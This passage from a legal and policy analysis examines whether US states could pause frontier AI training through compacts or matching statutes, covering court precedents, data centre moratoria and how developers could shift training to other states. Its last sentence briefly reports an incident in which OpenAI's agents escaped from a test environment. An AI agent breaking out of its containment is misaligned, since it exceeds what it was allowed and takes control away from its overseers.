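Member states might also want to punish nonmembers by refusing their AI systems while admitting similar ones from other members. Mississippi once refused milk from states that would not accept its own, but the Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976). A sales ban would therefore have to apply to every system above the limit, including those from member states.

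The condition could help the law in court. If one state paused alone, developers would argue that it had disrupted a national industry without making anyone safer, because the training would continue elsewhere. A state could argue more convincingly that its law improved safety if the law took effect only when enough states had joined. Such a law would also impose a larger total burden, but judges would have a plausible benefit to weigh against it.

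### Pausing buildings instead of training

The state measures closest to a pause concern data centres. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt large new data centres, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order lasts a year and covers sites that use 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits for these sites unless the application was already complete. The halt will end once the state has finished writing its standards.

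Fourteen state legislatures had introduced restrictions on new data centres by then, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Maine's legislature passed a freeze until November 2027 on sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

Neither New York's order nor Maine's bill depended on what other states did. Neither would have stopped AI training, because a developer can keep using its existing chips while the state refuses permits for new buildings. Supporters also had different reasons than people who want an AI pause. Hochul, for example, cited electricity bills and natural resources.

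State legislators have come closer to restricting AI systems themselves. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) says that the RAISE Act New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a system in the state if it posed an unreasonable risk of a disaster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws enacted in New York, California and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. If any legislator has proposed a state ban on training, the proposal has attracted little notice.

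In September 2026 the sponsors of those three laws called on the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said this should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, defends state AI laws on subjects such as fraud and children's safety but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. If legislators this interested in AI safety are not proposing state pauses, a campaign for one would have to start by persuading them.

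### A compact or matching statutes

States could adopt a conditional pause as a formal compact or as separate statutes with the same condition. A compact could hold its members to a notice period, but it would clearly be an agreement under the Compact Clause. It would need Congress's consent only if it increased the members' power at the expense of federal supremacy.

Each member could ban training within its borders on its own, so under *U.S. Steel* the compact would arguably give it no new power. But supporters of the popular vote compact can also cite the states' explicit power over electors, which would not help an AI compact. Such a compact would cover an industry that Congress can regulate, and it would be meant to change national AI policy over the president's opposition. A court could reasonably see that as a greater danger to federal supremacy than the tax compact.

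Separate statutes would be safer if they created no joint body and each legislature could freely repeal its own. A court might still treat them as an agreement because they depended on one another. To reduce that risk, a state could copy the New England banking laws in *Northeast Bancorp* and set a general test without naming partners. Its ban might apply whenever states with 70 percent of the country's AI computing power limited training, whatever form their laws took. But any state could then leave without notice, and the others could not sue it for breaking a contract.

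Separate statutes would also make it somewhat harder for the federal government to challenge the pause in court. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that a lawsuit can challenge only one state's law at a time. But if the threshold is 70 percent and the members have 75, a judge who blocks the law in a state with 10 percent lowers the total to 65, and every other state's ban lapses too. The statutes could avoid this by continuing to count a state while its case was under way, but the other states would then have to pause while developers in that state kept working.

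If Congress consented, a formal compact would be the stronger choice, partly because consent would remove the commerce objection. However, a Congress willing to approve an AI pause by compact could pass one for the whole country.

A state should also avoid making its ban wait for foreign countries, as the hypothetical statute described earlier does. The Compact Clause also covers agreements with a "foreign Power". In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions policy. A ban with a condition involving China would face the same objection.

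### How easily developers could move the work

Opponents of New York's moratorium predicted that data centres would go elsewhere. The operator Digital Realty told Reuters that investment would probably leave the state. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, told Higgins (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*) that data centres "will just move to the states with more favorable regulations". These are predictions, and Digital Realty has an interest in the outcome, but a company that has not started building can easily choose another site.

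A pause on training would be even easier to escape, because developers would not have to move any buildings. They can often use the same chips to train new systems or to answer customers' questions. Suppose a developer has 60 percent of its chips in states that join the pause and 40 percent elsewhere, and uses 35 percent of its total for training. It could do just as much training as before by moving all of it outside the pausing states, and use the remaining 65 percent of its chips to serve customers.

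With these invented numbers, the pause would reduce training only if more than 65 percent of the developer's chips were in member states. If 80 percent were, the developer could use at most the other 20 percent for training, a little over half of what it used before. The real threshold would also depend on where the largest sites were. Developers could build new sites outside the member states, so a share that was high enough in the first year might be too low by the third.

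A pause in a few states that host data centres would therefore probably not be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, but a company in San Francisco can direct a training run in Texas. California could restrict that run only by banning work done outside the state, and that kind of ban is the hardest to defend in court. Companies could also move the staff who direct training, though that would be slower and more expensive than reassigning chips.

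States with many customers would have more influence if they banned sales. The nineteen members of the popular vote compact have about 42 percent of the US population, and few developers would willingly give up that market. But a sales ban would still let a developer train a system, use it internally and sell it in other states or abroad. It also would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping from a test environment, an incident the company disclosed in July 2026.
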